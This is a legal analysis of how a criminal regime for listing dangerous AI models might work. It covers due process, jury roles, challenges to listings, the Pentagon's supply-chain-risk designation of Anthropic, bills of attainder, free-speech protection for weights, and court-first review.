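The first factor favours Model A's developer, which could lose its main product immediately and might never recover the lost sales. The second does too, because the developer knows the model well and can easily point out a flaw in the agency's test. The third favours the agency if the danger is real, since people would keep using the model during a long hearing. On balance, the developer is probably entitled to a short written exchange but not to anything like a trial.

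The government might reply that it owes nobody an individual hearing when it makes a general rule. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without giving each owner a hearing. But in 1908 the Court had required a hearing for landowners whom the city was charging individually for paving their street. A drug listing is usually more like the tax increase, because it covers a molecule that anyone could make. A listing of Model A affects one company far more than anyone else, so that company has a good claim to a hearing. The 50,000 downloaders would probably get at most a chance to comment.

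A recent case supports the developer. The Defense Department must publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies", and in 2024 it listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. Listed companies lose the right to compete for the department's contracts and for some other federal money. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution requires advance notice even though the statute does not. The court found that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and considered a reply before making the listing final. A criminal ban would harm a company more than losing contracts, so an AI agency should expect to owe a developer at least the same notice and chance to reply.

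Mark and Scher call the due-process concerns "negligible" for a system that requires approval before release, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Their conclusion applies less well to a list, because a company waiting for approval does not yet have a right to deploy its model, whereas Model A's developer had been deploying it lawfully for three months.

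### When the agency can act first

The government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry that inspectors believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong. In 1974 it let officials seize a yacht without warning, since the owner could otherwise have sailed it away.

In *Hesai*, the Defense Department argued that companies might use advance notice to hide their links to the Chinese government. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument because the department had given no specific reason to expect this of Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list once. The court also found that a general appeal to national security was not enough.

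An AI agency could argue that Model A is spreading too quickly for a 30-day public notice. People downloaded it 50,000 times in three months, or about 540 times a day. At that rate, they would download some 16,000 more copies during the notice period, even if the announcement did not set off a rush. But the agency could still send the developer its test results in confidence and allow three days for a reply. People would download about 1,600 more copies in that time, or fewer if the developer agreed to take the weights down in the meantime.

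The agency would have less excuse for skipping notice if the developer alone had the weights, because nobody could download them and the developer might agree to suspend the service while it argued its case.

### Who decides what at trial

If the dispute reaches a criminal court, three different bodies answer the main questions.

| Question | Who decides | How sure they must be |
|---|---|---|
| Is Model A dangerous enough to list? | The agency | As sure as the statute requires, which is normally well short of certainty |
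| What does the list entry cover, and was it in force? | The judge | These are questions of law, with no standard of proof |
| Did the accused deploy Model A or a model made from it, with the required knowledge? | The jury | Beyond reasonable doubt |

This division helps prosecutors. They do not have to explain in open court how Model A helps someone make a virus. They also avoid inconsistent verdicts, such as a jury in Ohio acquitting because it thinks the model is harmless while a jury in Texas convicts over the same model. And they need experts only to prove which model it is, which is usually easier than proving that it is dangerous.

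Critics can fairly object that the agency decides the most important question, whether the model is dangerous, on weaker evidence than a jury would need. If officials think there is a 70 percent chance that Model A meets the standard, they may well be allowed to list it, and a court reviewing the listing would usually ask only whether the evidence reasonably supported their decision. A jury could not convict on a 70 percent chance, yet someone could go to prison for deploying a model that nobody had found dangerous beyond reasonable doubt.

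The Supreme Court has strictly protected the jury's role. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a judge told the jury that a defendant's false statements on federal loan forms were "material", meaning that they could have influenced officials. An appeals court reversed the conviction, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed, because materiality was an element of the crime and the jury had to decide it. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court required a jury even for civil fines when the US securities regulator accuses someone of fraud.

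The government argues that danger is not an element of a listing offence. The crime is knowingly breaking a public safety rule. Similarly, a driver charged with speeding cannot ask the jury to find that the road was empty and the limit too low. This argument is probably sufficient under current law. But if the jury can't consider whether the agency was right to list a model, it becomes more important that a judge can.

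### Can the accused attack the listing?

The government's best precedent for refusing to let a defendant contest a listing at trial is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Albert Yakus, a Boston-area meat dealer, had sold beef above the maximum price set by wartime officials. Congress had created a special court to hear challenges to these prices and required anyone who objected to file a protest within 60 days. Yakus had not filed one, and the Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the price at his criminal trial because he had passed up a fair chance to do so earlier. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress should not be able to make a court convict someone while forbidding it to consider whether the rule was valid.

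A 60-day limit on challenges to Model A's listing would run out on 31 July. A start-up that first learned in October that its model came from Model A would have had no real chance to object. Justice Lewis Powell raised a similar concern in a 1978 case about asbestos rules. He doubted that small contractors around the country read the Federal Register, and he suggested that *Yakus* might apply only in wartime.

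In *Touby*, by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted that a defendant can challenge a temporary drug listing at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wrote separately that this opportunity was essential to his vote, and called it "a constitutional necessity" when an agency's standards carry criminal penalties. The other seven Justices did not say that the Constitution required this defence, but they relied on it when they upheld the statute.

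Marshall cited *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), in which prosecutors charged immigrants with returning to the United States after deportation. The Court held that the government could not use a deportation order to prove an element of the crime if the defendant had never had a meaningful chance to have a court review the order. In an AI prosecution, the government would likewise use a list entry to prove an element of the crime.

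Congress chose the strictest rule for terrorist organisations. The State Department designates them, and anyone who knowingly gives one material support, such as money or training, can go to prison for up to 20 years. Under 8 U.S.C. 1189(a)(8), a defendant may not argue at trial that the designation was invalid. Only the organisation can challenge it, in the D.C. Circuit, within 30 days of publication.

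In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the department had violated two Iranian opposition groups' rights by designating them without notice. The department had to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the groups answer, at least in writing, as the court later recounted in *Hesai*. The court left the designation in force while the department did so. Meanwhile, prosecutors in California had charged Roya Rahmani and others with raising money for one of the groups. The defendants argued that the designation was unconstitutional, but the Ninth Circuit let the prosecution go ahead because it read the crime as requiring only that the group had been on the list, whether or not it belonged there. The State Department removed the group from the list in 2012.

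| Regime | Who can challenge the rule before a prosecution | Can the accused challenge it at trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime price limits | Anyone subject to them, within 60 days | No |
| Temporary drug listing | Nobody | Yes |
| Terrorist designation | The organisation, within 30 days | No |

The rule for terrorist designations would work badly for AI models, because a designated group has a strong reason to defend itself but the developer of a listed model may not. If the agency listed an open-weight model from a Chinese company, the company might have no interest in suing in Washington, and a foreign company with no presence in the United States may have no due-process rights there. American companies that used the model would have the most to lose, but under that rule they could not sue.

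Congress could instead let any user challenge a listing in one court of appeals, and let defendants challenge it when prosecuted if they had no fair chance to do so earlier. The judge would decide the issue before trial, from the agency's record. The military draft provides a precedent. In *Estep v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court let a man who refused to join the army argue that his draft board had exceeded its powers, and a year later it ruled that the judge, not the jury, should decide that question. The judge would still give weight to an AI agency's expertise, but a court could not imprison anyone on the basis of a listing that had no real evidence behind it.

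### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest example of an official label aimed at one AI company is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

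Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. The two courts reached opposite results within a month of each other.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond and had misapplied the first statute. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo, and its main argument was that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, which the government did not dispute in court. Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had raised it first. An agency that lists AI models could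 easily make a similar technical mistake, so it has a strong practical reason to hear from the developer before acting.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might limit how a product works. It accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found no retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

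Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at people who secretly sabotage a product, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, argues that the ruling lets a law meant to protect against foreign spying be used to pressure American suppliers. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

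The majority's ruling on notice is the part that matters most for a listing offence. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation. Anthropic replied, but Hegseth refused to change his mind, so the majority held that the delay was harmless. It also held that the need for speed had justified the delay. Five weeks earlier, a different panel of the same court had refused to excuse the lack of notice in *Hesai*. One difference between the cases is that Anthropic had sent the Pentagon a full reply by the time the court ruled.

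If courts applied the Anthropic reasoning to Model A, the agency could list the model before hearing the developer's objections, and the developer's staff would risk prison in the meantime. A court would probably be less forgiving of the agency here, because the government has wide freedom to choose its own suppliers, as even Lin accepted, but less freedom to forbid everyone else to use a product.

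Judges may defer heavily to officials on any AI risk that involves national security. At the May oral argument over Anthropic's attempt to block a US supply-risk label, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every large model. If unpredictability alone could justify a listing, an agency could list any of them.

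On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

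### Political targeting and bills of attainder

A criminal list would give a President who disliked a company a stronger weapon than a procurement label. The concern is plausible, since Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in the post announcing his February order. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Hegseth publicly celebrated, as Rozenshtein noted, and said the restriction showed that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

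A developer can sue if officials list its model to punish its speech. But the government can generally win by showing that it would have listed the model anyway. If the model helps beginners make a virus, an official's grudge may make no legal difference. Perhaps it shouldn't, since the public needs protection from the model whatever the official's motives. The unfairness is in not listing an equally dangerous rival.

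The best protection against selective listing is probably to limit the agency's choice of which models to examine. Congress could require the agency to test every model above a certain size, in order of release, and to publish the scores. A listed company could then see whether a rival had scored as badly without being listed. A technical body outside the President's immediate circle could run the tests, although the President may be able to replace its head.

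Developers might also invoke the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. The ban applies to acts of the legislature, so it would rarely help a developer whose model an agency had listed. It would be relevant if Congress itself put Model A on the list, or voted to keep a listing that was about to expire.

Even then the argument would usually fail, because a bill of attainder must punish someone as well as single them out. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The D.C. Circuit rejected Kaspersky's attainder claim the following year because Congress was reasonably trying to keep Russia out of government computers. It rejected a similar claim from TikTok in 2024. A developer would have a better case if Congress banned all of its models, including the harmless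 ones, and members openly said they wanted to punish it.

### Is publishing weights free speech?

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to a ban on publishing weights. Developers' favourite precedent comes from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He argued that programmers explain ideas to one another in source code, and that the licence was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no final ruling followed. Mark and Scher point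 out that the case therefore binds no court today.

On one view, the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which people can't read. One decent objection is that nobody can read the numbers in a digital film either, yet the film is protected. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a film file reproduces something that a person made to be watched, whereas weights produce answers that nobody has written yet. A better objection is that some researchers study weights to find out how models work, and share them so that others can check their results. A licence to study the model would largely address this.

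Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law regulated what the program did when someone ran it. The government needs an important reason for such a law, and the law must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing Model A's weights would probably meet this test, since publishing them always gives other people the ability to run the model. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied a similar test when it upheld the law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used the app.

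The timing of court review could still be a legal problem. Mark and Scher expect that, if the First Amendment applies at all, courts will treat limits on releasing models as an "administrative prior restraint" and permit them if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and bear the burden of proof. An emergency listing that lasted six months without a judge's approval might not meet that standard.

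A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. If the agency tried to suppress a paper explaining how the developer trained Model A, it would have to show that the paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The list should therefore cover the weights but not descriptions of them.

### Should a court go first?

Some proposals would require the government to convince a judge before it could block a model. One is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws,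 in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

The critics have a point about the word "imminent". Suppose the agency can prove that beginners complete six of the ten hardest steps with Model A and only two without it, but knows of nobody planning an attack. A judge might well find that no catastrophe is imminent, even though the model is dangerous. If the agency had to wait until police discovered a plot, the plotters would already have the weights.

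In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for officials to be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, which would let officials step in before a dangerous model existed. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. That worry is reasonable for expensive testing requirements, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one, but less convincing for the power to block training, since Anthropic would be among the first companies to face it.

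Going to court first can be quick, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. Its limited reach is a larger problem than speed, because it binds the developer and those working with the developer, but not 50,000 strangers who have the weights. To make deployment a crime for everyone, the government would still need a public listing.

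Congress could combine the two by letting the agency list a model at once and requiring it to ask a judge for approval within a week. American surveillance law works roughly like this. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve a wiretap on a suspected spy but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI statute could make the listing lapse after 14 days unless a judge found that the tests supported it. The judge would not need proof that an attack was imminent. The developer and any affected user could argue against the listing, and judges could examine the most sensitive evidence in private. If the judge rejected the listing, prosecutors would have to drop any charges based on it.
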